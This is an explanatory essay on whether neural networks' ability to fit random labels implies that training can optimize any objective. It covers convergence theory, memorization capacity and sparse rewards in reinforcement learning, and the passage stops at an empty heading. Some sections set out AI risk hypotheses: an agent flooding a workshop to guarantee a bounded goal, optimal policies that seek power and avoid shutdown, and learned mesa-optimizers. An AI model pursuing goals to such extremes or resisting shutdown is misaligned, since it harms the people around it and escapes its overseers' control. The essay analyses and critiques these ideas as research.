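# Whether fitting arbitrary labels shows that training can optimize arbitrary objectives

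## The random-label experiment and the argument built on it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers a little at a time until the function's outputs are close to the ones its builders want. In 2016, a group of researchers, most of them at Google, showed that ordinary image-recognition networks, trained in the ordinary way, can learn to reproduce randomly assigned labels, such as "truck" for one picture of a frog and "ship" for the next. The result became one of the best known in deep learning, the study of networks with many layers. People can also use it to argue that AI is risky. If training can reach a perfect score on random labels, perhaps it can do so on anything, and some of the goals people might set a machine have best-scoring solutions that nobody would want.

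### Parameters, loss and test data

Take the task in most of these experiments, which is to sort small photographs into ten classes. Write θ for the full list of parameters. Given a picture x, the network computes ten probabilities, f_θ(x), one for each class. People have already labeled each of the n pictures in a collection, and the training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels, on average:

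L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

For classification, ℓ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of log 10, about 2.3. A network that gives every correct label a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, a training loss of practically zero means that the parameters are practically at a global minimum, a setting at which the loss is as low as it can be. For many other objectives, nobody knows the best achievable score in advance, so this check is not available.

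Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter grows, and each step moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small number called the learning rate. In practice the computer estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, and this version is called stochastic gradient descent. A full pass through the examples is an epoch. Because the rule uses only the slope at the current point, it could in principle settle in a shallow valley while a much deeper one lies elsewhere, and for a long time theorists had reason to fear that it would.

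People ultimately want a classifier to label new pictures correctly, not just to reach a low training loss. In their philosophical study of this literature, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish a classifier's error rate on the training examples from its probability of error on a new picture from the same source. Researchers estimate that probability with a test set of pictures not used in training. A network generalizes well when the two error rates are close.

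All of this is supervised learning, in which every example comes with the wanted output attached. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply those outputs. The model acts, a person or a program scores the outcome with a reward, and training changes the parameters so that highly rewarded behavior becomes more likely. The trained model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In both cases, "objective" means whatever score the designers set up a training process to raise or lower. Rothschild (2026) plays down the difference between the two kinds of learning in *The New Associationism*, a paper on what deep learning can teach about human learning. He holds that language models and game-playing agents all learn from evaluative feedback and differ primarily in how much work it takes to generate that feedback. What random labels can show depends a good deal on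 whether that difference in work is minor or central.

### Fitting random labels

In the original experiment, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 held-back ones in ten classes. Each picture kept its random label throughout training. They kept everything else the same, including the learning rate and the schedule on which it shrinks. They tested a small version of Inception (an image-recognition design, here with about 1.6 million parameters), a small version of the older AlexNet, and plain networks with one or three hidden layers. They repeated the experiment with the full-sized Inception V3 on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes.

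Inception reached 100% accuracy on the random CIFAR-10 labels, though one might expect training to stall or slow to a crawl when there is nothing to learn. On the test set it scored 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing. The table compares the random-label runs with runs of the same networks on the true labels, all without regularization (extra devices used to keep a network from fitting its examples too closely).

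| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | True | 100.0% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | True | 100.0% | 52.39% |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100.0% | 10.48% |
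| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | True | 100.0% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The ImageNet figure is below 100%, but the network still learned the randomly assigned label for over 1.2 million pictures, with a thousand possible labels for each. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels, and they thought some adjustment would probably have brought the figure to 100%.

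They also destroyed the images, either by scrambling each image's pixels in a different order or by replacing the images with random noise. The networks still fitted the training data, and they began to fit noise sooner than they began to fit real pictures with random labels. Zhang and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happened because two random images differ more from each other than two photographs of cats do, which makes it easier to give them unrelated labels. When they randomized only some of the labels, the network fitted the true and false labels together, and its test error rose steadily with the share of false ones.

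Training took modestly longer on random labels than on true ones. The loss was slower to start falling, because the corrections for different pictures have nothing in common at first, but then it fell fast. The published account describes the increase in training time as a small constant factor. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, puts the time at 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with true labels. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) states more loosely that standard training reaches such memorizing networks in about the same time as it takes with correct labels.

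There were exceptions from the beginning, and they are easy to lose in the retelling. Most of the random-label runs had regularization switched off. With weight decay on, which penalizes large parameters, Inception and the plain networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels, but AlexNet did not converge at all. On ImageNet, weight decay alone brought training accuracy on random labels down from 95.20% to 87.81%. (Weight decay alters the objective, strictly speaking, so a network that fits fewer labels under it may still be doing well by the altered score. AlexNet's failure is harder to explain away like this.)

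Later experiments confirm the main result and put clearer limits on it. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks of many widths on different fractions of CIFAR-10. Fitting more random labels required wider networks. In some settings the required width rose much more steeply than it did for true labels, though in others the two overlapped. They estimate from their curves that, on a very large dataset, a network must be trained on each picture about 35 times to get 95% of random labels right, compared with about 10 times for true labels. When they raised the batch size and learning rate along with the amount of data, a network that had memorized every random label could not fully memorize labels for images of random pixels within 100 epochs, except on the smallest fractions of the data.

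The same thing happens in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers to continue random strings of zeros and ones, each a hundred digits long, from a set of 100,000. The networks memorized the strings up to a ceiling that rose in proportion to the number of parameters, but the largest networks failed to converge at the learning rate used for all the others. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Every model completely memorized random datasets that were small enough for its capacity, and reached a ceiling on larger ones. The paper notes that gradient descent is "not guaranteed to find the global optima", so a model's true capacity may be higher than the one observed.

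Fairly stated, the finding is still remarkable. A network large enough for its data will usually fit whatever labels it is given, provided the settings keep training stable.

### What the experiment was for

Zhang and colleagues were studying generalization, not AI risk. Classical learning theory guarantees that if the class of functions a learning method can return is simple enough, performance on the training examples is a reliable guide to performance on new ones. Large networks have far too many parameters to count as simple in this sense, yet they did well on new pictures. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that a natural way to save the theory was to suppose that gradient descent only ever reaches a small, simple part of what the network could express. The random-label experiment ruled this out. If the reachable functions were simple, a network trained on random labels, which must do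 badly on new pictures, would also have done badly on its training pictures, and it did not.

The design is close to ideal for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues stress that randomizing the labels changes the data but no other property of the learning problem, so neither the network nor the training method can by itself explain good generalization on the true labels. They also conclude, almost in passing, that whatever makes optimization easy must differ from what makes networks generalize.

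Two of the five researchers later put the point more strongly in a textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021). They write that the optimization method is "insensitive to properties of the data", since it works even on random labels. In context, they are warning theorists that proving gradient descent converges may do nothing to explain why the resulting model generalizes. A hasty reader could take "data" to mean "whatever one asks for" and conclude that training can optimize arbitrary objectives.

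### Edge instantiation

The other half of the argument comes from a different literature and is about what optima look like. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky (2016) hypothesized that for most goals we might try to write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution is an extreme that looks strange or terrible to us. The name refers to the edge of the space of possible solutions, where such extremes lie. A scoring rule may rank the ordinary outcome we have in mind high but rank one of these extremes higher.

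His main example comes from the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, meaning it should pour in about four buckets of water and stop. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score better than four, so the designer tries a more modest goal. The score is now 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so extra water can't raise it above 1.

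The agent cannot be certain of success, however, and it chooses the plan with the highest expected score. With only two possible scores, the expected score of a plan is just its probability of success:

E[score | plan] = 1 × P(at least four buckets | plan) + 0 × P(fewer | plan)

Suppose that pouring four buckets and shutting down works with probability 0.999, since a bucket might leak or somebody might scoop some water out. Building helper machines that keep refilling the cauldron, and flood the workshop in the process, works with probability 0.9999. The agent floods the workshop because that plan is more likely to succeed. Even though the goal has an upper limit, nothing limits the effort the agent puts into making sure it is met.

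Yudkowsky considers the obvious fixes and expects most of them to fail. An agent forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms would build other agents to do the carrying. If the agent may accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, flooding still qualifies, and one component that ranks the acceptable plans by some other measure may be enough to select it. The examples rest on an observation he credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that maximizing some features of an outcome tends to push the features left out of the score to extreme values. Yudkowsky presents all this as a hypothesis about advanced agents and supports it with imagined cases.

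*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) studies optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of an environment with a finite number of states and actions. It finds that optimal policies tend to seek power when the environment contains ways for the agent to be shut down or destroyed. It also conjectures that agents that weigh the distant future almost as heavily as the present will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But the theorems are about optimal policies, and the paper cautions that trained policies are rarely optimal. Random-label fitting might seem to close this gap between optimal and trained policies.

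### The argument in four steps

Put together, the two halves give the following.

1. Training reaches the global minimum even when the labels are meaningless.
2. So whether training reaches the optimum does not depend on what the objective asks for.
3. Many objectives that we might set have extreme optima.
4. So training on those objectives will produce extreme policies.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, so it is best treated as a reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues supply the first step, the textbook by Hardt and Recht comes close to the second if "objective" means only the labels, and Yudkowsky's hypothesis is the third. The closest match to the first half as a claim about advanced AI is a forum post, *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, which suggests that gradient descent may be good at reaching distant optima but bases this on a different phenomenon.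 The full argument is still worth setting out because each step sounds reasonable next to the one before it, yet the whole draws a strong conclusion from an experiment on image classification.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, from "any labels" to "any objective". Zhang and colleagues varied the labels but kept the same kind of problem. In every run, the loss was of the same type, each example had a definite answer, and training corrected the network by comparing its output with that answer. The experiment can therefore show that the content of the answers matters little, but not that these other features matter little, since they never changed. The second step needs other evidence, and the obvious place to test it is reinforcement learning, where the network isn't given correct answers.

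The third step is about many objectives, not all of them, and some objectives have ordinary optima. If the objective is to imitate people, the best possible score goes to a system that behaves just as people do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced learner trained in this way would still present a risk of human extinction, and find fault with all of them. The random-label objective is also harmless, since its optimum is a network that gives 50,000 arbitrary answers to 50,000 pictures. None of the experiments that show training reaching an optimum uses an objective whose optimum is a disaster, so the argument has to extend their finding to such objectives.

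The fourth step treats the optimum as unique, but a large network usually has many global minima, and networks at different minima can behave very differently on new inputs. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* shows this with true labels, where the details of the training method affect which of several equally good fits it reaches. A perfect training score therefore doesn't determine how a network behaves on other inputs.

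### Extreme policies and systems that seek extremes

The argument's conclusion, that training finds an extreme policy, is easy to confuse with the claim that the trained system seeks extremes. The first claim means that, of all the behaviors the network could have, training selects one that scores very high and looks extreme to us. The second means that the network, once running, internally weighs possible plans against some goal of its own and picks the top one.

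*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) provides the standard terms for the distinction. Every AI system is optimized for something, but it may not itself optimize for anything. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer. If the trained network itself searches through possible plans and selects among them according to an objective, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. The paper gives the example of an image classifier, which training has optimized for low error but which generally does no optimizing of its own.

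The random-label network is an even clearer example. Gradient descent drove its loss almost to zero, the lowest value the objective allows, yet the trained network pursues no goal. Given a training image, it returns the arbitrary label assigned to that image. If fitting random labels is evidence of powerful optimization, it is evidence only about the base optimizer, gradient descent.

In Yudkowsky's cauldron example, the agent itself compares plans, calculates probabilities and prefers 0.9999 to 0.999 while it works on the task. To use the example, the four-step argument has to move this ranking into training, where gradient descent compares policies instead of plans. That change is legitimate because edge instantiation is a hypothesis about high-scoring solutions in general. But the resulting policy, which floods the workshop, need not involve any reasoning about floods. For example, a robot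 trained in simulation with a reward for every liter poured might learn only a reflex to pour whenever it holds a full bucket. This policy would be extreme and would ruin the floor, even though the robot does no internal search for extremes.

Conversely, training might stop far short of the optimum and still produce a system that plans well toward some rough goal it picked up during training. The cauldron problem would then arise inside the system when it chose a plan, however poor its training score had been. This worry does not depend on the premise that training reaches global minima, and refuting the four steps would not remove it.

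## Why a large network can fit any labels

Under ordinary settings, training a large network reaches the global minimum even when the labels are meaningless, so the first step of the argument holds. Theorists now understand fairly well why. Some choice of parameters must give every training example its assigned label, and gradient descent must find such a choice from a random start. Proving that one exists takes a page of algebra, but proving that gradient descent finds one was an open problem until 2018.

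### A small network that fits any labels

Alongside their experiments, Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels on n distinct inputs, where d is the count of numbers that make up each input. The network has one hidden layer, a row of simple units called neurons between the input and the output. Each neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line, a rule known as ReLU. In symbols, the network is

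c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0), with j running from 1 to n.

The network uses the d numbers in a to turn each input into a single number, its position on a line. Almost any choice of a gives different inputs different positions. If we sort the inputs by position and put one threshold b just below each, neuron j outputs a nonzero value on the jth input and all later ones, and zero on all earlier ones. We can then choose the output weights w in order. The first weight gives the first input its label, the second gives the second input its label without changing the output on the first, and so on.

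For example, three inputs could be at positions 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and target outputs of 1, 0 and 1. On the first input only the first neuron is active, so 0.5w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 2. On the second input that neuron contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3, so the second neuron must contribute −3, which gives w₂ = −6. On the third input the first two neurons contribute 5 − 9 = −4, so the third must contribute 5, which gives w₃ = 10. Any other three target outputs would also work, because each new weight has one equation to satisfy and a nonzero coefficient in that equation.

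The network's parameters are n thresholds, n output weights and the d numbers in a. Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 pictures to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, so d is 2,352. With 50,000 training pictures, the total is 102,352 parameters. Their small Inception network had sixteen times as many. A more efficient design could not reduce the 102,352 by much, because fitting n arbitrary points generally takes on the order of n parameters, as Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) point out in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*.

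This construction explains very little about training, though. Its weights swing between large positive and negative values, and someone has to solve for them in the right order. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, stress that the existence of a perfect fit doesn't explain why gradient descent finds one, and in general it might not. As Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) recall in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Blum and Rivest proved some thirty years earlier that training a neural network is NP-complete if one assumes nothing about the problem, which means that no known fast method always works. Something about large networks, random starting points and ordinary data must make the problem easier in this case.

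### How the errors shrink

Suppose for simplicity that the network outputs one number, f(x), and that the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Write rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the error on example i. The gradient of this loss is Σⱼ rⱼ∇f(xⱼ), where ∇f(xⱼ) lists how strongly the output on example j responds to each parameter. A small step of gradient descent therefore changes the parameters by

Δθ = −η Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ),

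and this changes the output on example i by about

∇f(xᵢ)·Δθ = −η Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ rⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ).

With very small steps, the whole list of errors follows one equation:

dr/dt = −Kr.

K, called the neural tangent kernel, is a table with one row and one column per training example. The entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much a training step taken to raise the output on input i also raises the output on input j. Du and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer, training only the weights leading into that layer. In this network, Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two inputs, xᵢ·xⱼ, times the share of neurons active on both.

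The loss falls at the rate rᵀKr. K is positive definite if rᵀKr is above zero for every list of errors r except all zeros. The loss then keeps falling as long as any error remains, so training can't stall before it reaches a perfect fit. Du and colleagues proved that K is positive definite at a random start, with high probability, if the network is wide enough and no two inputs are parallel. Two pictures are parallel if one is a brightened copy of the other, with every pixel value multiplied by the same number. Real datasets rarely contain such pairs.

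K depends on the parameters, which change during training, so a K that starts out positive definite might not stay so. A wide enough network prevents this. Its output sums the contributions of a huge number of neurons, so a tiny change in each can change the output a lot. The network can therefore fit its labels while every neuron's weights stay close to their initial values. Few neurons then switch between active and inactive, so K hardly changes.

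Once K is fixed, the labels affect training only through the initial errors, because K itself depends only on the inputs and the random starting parameters. This is why meaningless labels are no obstacle. A network in this regime behaves like a linear model, a weighted sum of fixed features, and fitting a linear model to arbitrary labels means solving n equations in n unknowns. Zhang and colleagues fitted every label in MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, by solving one such linear system, which took under three minutes on a workstation.

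### Two examples with equal or opposite labels

The smallest interesting case has two training examples and K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The 0.5 means that a step correcting one output also moves the other output half as far in the same direction. The equation becomes

dr₁/dt = −(r₁ + 0.5r₂)
dr₂/dt = −(0.5r₁ + r₂).

Suppose the network initially outputs 0 for both inputs. If both labels are 1, the two errors are equal and stay equal, so dr₁/dt = −1.5r₁, because correcting one error also reduces the other. If the labels are 1 and −1, the errors are opposite and stay opposite, so dr₁/dt = −0.5r₁, because each correction partly undoes the other. An error that decays at rate λ takes ln(100)/λ units of time to reach 1% of its starting size, which is about 3.1 for equal labels and 9.2 for opposite ones.

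| Time | Error left, equal labels | Error left, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 22% | 61% |
| 3.1 | 1% | 21% |
| 9.2 | 0.0001% | 1% |

Any other pair of labels is a mixture of these two patterns. With labels 1 and 0, for instance, half of the first error decays at the fast rate and half at the slow one. The network also fits opposite labels, but takes three times as long.

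The extra time depends on how similar the inputs are. If the 0.5 were 0.99, the error on opposite labels would decay at rate 0.01 and need about 460 units of time. If it were 1, the network could never give the two inputs different outputs. This supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why networks began to fit random noise sooner than photographs.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked out the same calculation for n examples. K then has n patterns of error, its eigenvectors v₁ to vₙ, and each shrinks at its own rate λᵢ without changing shape. After k steps the remaining squared error is close to

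Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢ·y)².

Arora and colleagues computed the patterns for pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. True labels lay mostly along the fast patterns, presumably because pictures that look alike tend to share a label. Random labels were spread almost evenly over fast and slow patterns, which explains why they take longer to fit. They also built the worst possible labels by copying the slowest pattern, and training on those was very slow. According to the theory, a wide enough network will eventually fit any labels, but a few labelings may take longer to fit than anyone would train.

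### The convergence theorems and their widths

Theorems from 2018 and 2019 made this argument rigorous, at first for impractically large networks. The proof by Du and colleagues required a hidden layer with on the order of n⁶/λ₀⁴ neurons, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of K for an infinitely wide network. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, n⁶ alone is about 10²⁸. In the original experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons fitted 99% of the random labels.

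Allen-Zhu and colleagues extended the result to networks with many layers, to stochastic gradient descent, and to the convolutional and residual designs common in image recognition. They showed that the loss surface around a random start is almost convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so the bad valleys theorists had feared are not nearby. They assumed that no two inputs coincide and that the width exceeds a polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between inputs. They acknowledged that the polynomials were too large to apply directly in practice. The theorem behind Arora and colleagues' formula for the errors requires a width that grows at least as fast as n⁷, which is even more than Du and colleagues required.

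Networks can fit arbitrary labels at far smaller widths than the proofs require. *A Comparative Analysis of the Optimization and Generalization Property* (2019) fitted random labels on 50 examples with a network 10,000 neurons wide. The loss fell exponentially at all six initialization scales tested.

Later work closed much of the gap. Bombari and colleagues showed in 2022 that K is well behaved in deep networks once the layers are about √n neurons wide, up to logarithmic factors, and that gradient descent then reaches zero loss from a suitably chosen start. A width of √n gives about n parameters between two layers, which is roughly the fewest that could work. They noted that this is close to practice, since Zhang and colleagues had used about a million parameters for 50,000 pictures and 24 million for 1.2 million. Their theorem assumes smooth neurons and layers that don't widen much with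 depth.

Most of these proofs keep the parameters close to their starting values, which prevents the network from learning new features of its inputs, as useful networks do. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction for training that adds random noise to every step. They proved that the expected loss falls exponentially to a floor set by the noise. For networks with one hidden layer, the loss then goes to zero with high probability once the noise is switched off. The proof again requires wide networks, with a width of about n² for one hidden layer and n³ for deeper networks under the usual scaling, compared with n^(5/3) and n² in earlier noise-free proofs. Their only assumption about the labels is that they are bounded in size.

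Real networks do change their features, even on random labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 20,000 randomly labeled CIFAR-10 pictures and then retrained them on 25,000 different ones. In some settings the second round went faster than training from scratch, whether its labels were true or random, because the first layer had learned the main patterns of variation in small patches of the pictures, which don't depend on the labels. In other settings the second round was slower because the later layers had become too specialized. So fitting random labels isn't pure storage, and the fixed-K equation is an idealization. Still, the theorems and the experiments both support what the first premise needs, that the content of the labels does not stop a large enough network from fitting them.

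### Capacity, noise and regularization

No finite network can store unlimited labels, and several groups have measured how much fits. *How much do language models memorize?* measures how many bits the trained model saves when it is used to compress a random dataset. Small GPT-style transformers stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision increased storage by only about 9%.

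Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a much lower figure, about 0.785 bits per parameter, for small transformers that memorize a random label for each four-symbol input. The two teams used different tasks and training procedures, so neither figure is a constant of nature. Song and Ye's more useful result concerns time. Training time depended mainly on f, the share of the model's capacity that the labels take up, and it grew exponentially:

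epochs to fit ≈ 12 × exp(11.1f).

This gives about 37 epochs at a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 at half. The measurements only go up to f of about 0.51 and exclude runs that never finished, so training closer to capacity may take even longer.

The original experiments required the networks to memorize little per parameter. A random choice among ten classes carries log₂10, or 3.3 bits, so all the CIFAR-10 labels together contain about 166,000 bits, a tenth of a bit for each parameter of the small Inception network. The random ImageNet labels contain about 12.8 million bits, or half a bit for each of 24 million parameters. This higher load may partly explain why training accuracy on ImageNet stopped at 95%, although comparing capacities across such different networks is risky.

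Training can also fail to make a network memorize data it might have room for. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the memorization capacity of adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained while the original language model stays fixed. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest measurement was 2.00 bits per parameter. It came from the largest dataset, so the true capacity may be higher. On a smaller Qwen model and several other models, the measurement for the largest dataset was zero after 16,000 steps. The adapters had learned the general statistics of random text but, by the measure used, had not memorized any sequence.

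Noise also limits a network's ability to fit random labels. Tsipory and colleagues argue this from an earlier theorem, which shows that under enough noise, training loss and loss on new data must end up close together. With random labels, the loss on new data must be high, so the training loss must be high too. The network can fit the labels only if the noise shrinks at least as fast as 1/n as the number of examples, n, grows.

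Regularization is a less reliable barrier to fitting random labels. In the original experiments, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit them, but it was the exception. Inception still fitted 99.28% of the random labels when Zhang and colleagues flipped and rotated the pictures afresh in each epoch, though it needed longer training and a changed decay setting. A penalty aimed directly at memorization works better. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained networks on true labels and added an extra output layer to predict a random label for each picture from the network's internal representation. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, this layer got about 70% of the random labels right. On another network, dropout (switching off random neurons during training), weight decay and label smoothing (training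 toward slightly less certain labels) each lowered the layer's accuracy. When Becker and colleagues penalized the main network for making the random labels predictable, the layer's accuracy fell to chance. On CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 classes, the penalty left training accuracy on the true labels unchanged.

The most telling limit on the four-step argument is a theoretical result about weight decay. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) proves that, from a large random start, gradient descent generally fails to reach the global minimum of a loss that includes a weight-decay penalty unless the number of neurons is at least on the order of 2ⁿ or nᵈ, whichever is smaller. Here n is the number of examples and d is how many numbers each example contains. With 50 examples of 50 numbers each, the size of the 2019 demonstration, the threshold is about 10¹⁵ neurons,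 although 10,000 are plenty to fit the labels. Below the threshold, even as the penalty shrinks toward zero, training reaches a perfect fit but not the one with the smallest parameters. Adding one mild term to the objective is therefore enough to lose the guarantee of a global minimum, regardless of the labels.

### Five properties that make the task easy

This explanation depends on five properties of the task's form. Tasks that reward behavior, require search or involve new situations each lack some of these properties.

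1. Each example comes with the right answer. The error r is the output minus the label, so training knows both the direction and the size of the correction. Without the label there is no r to put into the equation.

2. Every unfitted example gives a gradient. Example j adds its own term, rⱼ∇f(xⱼ), to the update for as long as its error is not zero. When K is positive definite these terms cannot cancel out, so some downhill direction remains until the last example fits.

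3. The network can fit the examples almost independently. Getting one label right does not depend on having found the answer to another. Similar inputs with different labels do get in each other's way, as in the two-example case, but this costs time and does not block the fit. Partial success also counts, since a network with half its labels right already has a lower loss than one with none.

4. The loss has a known floor that training can reach. The floor is zero, and the construction with 2n + d parameters proves that a large enough network can reach it, or come as close as one likes with cross-entropy.

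5. Only a finite list of inputs counts. K has n rows because the loss depends on n outputs and on nothing else the network does. Guessing on new pictures did not raise the training loss of the random-label networks.

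## Rewards that arrive only on success

Training on random labels gives the model the wanted answer for every example and corrects every mistake. Much of reinforcement learning does neither. For example, a language model might write a solution to a mathematics problem, and a program then returns a reward of 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward is sparse, since a solution that goes wrong only in the last line earns 0, the same as gibberish. Developers train language models on mathematics and programming in this way and call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The best possible score is known to be 1 on every problem, but it is much harder to reach because the model has to happen to produce a right answer before training can make that answer more likely.

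### The push on an unlikely answer

Treat each complete answer as a single choice. The model gives every possible answer a raw score, called its logit, and the softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If z is the logit of the right answer and C is the sum of the exponentials for all the other answers, the right answer has probability

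p = e^z / (e^z + C), so that dp/dz = p(1 − p).

Supervised training lowers the cross-entropy loss, −log p. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so gradient descent raises z with strength

(1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected reward is just p, and following its gradient uphill raises z with strength

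p(1 − p).

This is a special case of a formula used in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020). Each action's logit changes in proportion to the product of the action's probability and how much its reward exceeds the current average.

The two strengths differ by a factor of p. At p = 1/2, the strength is 1/2 for supervised training and 1/4 for the reward, a difference that hardly matters. When p is one in a million, the strengths are almost 1 and about 0.000001. Supervised training pushes hardest where the model is most wrong, while the push from the reward is equally weak whether the model almost never or almost always produces the answer.

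To see the effect on training time, take a question with two possible answers, hold the wrong answer's logit at 0 and train only z. Then C = 1, and p = 10⁻⁶ corresponds to z ≈ −13.8. With very small steps, training follows

dz/dt = 1/(1 + e^z) with the answer supplied, and
dz/dt = e^z/(1 + e^z)² with the expected reward.

Each equation can be solved for t. Getting from z = −13.8 to z = 0, where p = 1/2, takes

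[z + e^z] ≈ 14.8 time units with the answer supplied, and
[e^z + 2z − e^(−z)] ≈ 1,000,027 time units with the expected reward,

where the brackets mean the value at the end minus the value at the start. The same formulas give the times for other starting points. The last column of the table shows how often a group of eight independent attempts would contain at least one right answer.

| Starting probability | Time to reach 1/2, answer supplied | Time to reach 1/2, expected reward | Groups of eight with a success |
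|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 13.3 | 57% |
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 | 0.8% |
| 0.0001% | 14.8 | 1,000,027 | 0.0008% |

Learning time grows like the logarithm of 1/p when the answer is supplied, but like 1/p when the model gets only the reward. Rothschild may be right that the two kinds of learning differ mainly in the work of generating feedback, but that extra work is enormous when the answer is unlikely.

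An untrained ten-class image network gives each label a probability of around 10%, so training it with only a reward for guessing the assigned label would take only about four times as long by this estimate. The probabilities are much smaller for language models because their answers are long. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a solution needs 20 particular tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 1/2 after the correct preceding tokens, the whole solution has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A supervised example of the solution would push on each of the 20 tokens with strength 1/2, but with only a reward at the end, the model has to get all 20 right before any of them is rewarded.

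### Eight attempts and no reward

The figure of a million time units is for training with the exact gradient, which requires the probability and reward of every possible answer. Real training estimates the gradient from a few attempts. In the controlled experiments in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model made eight attempts at each problem. At p = 10⁻⁶, only about one such group in 125,000 would contain a right answer.

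Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show what happens in all the other groups. GRPO, a widely used training method, scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(σ + ε).

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of attempts with positive Â and lowers the probability of those with negative Â. If all eight attempts fail, every rᵢ is 0 and so is r̄. Every Â is then 0, so the problem contributes nothing to the update, and more failed attempts would not change that.

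If one of the eight attempts succeeded, the average would be 1/8 and σ about 0.33, so the success would score about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Dividing by σ gives rare successes more weight but doesn't make them more frequent. If all eight attempts failed, punishing failure outright would not help much either, because it would shift probability from those eight wrong answers to all the others, nearly all of which are also wrong.

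Whether training on sparse rewards gets started therefore depends on coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to the rewarded behavior.

### Convergence in theory

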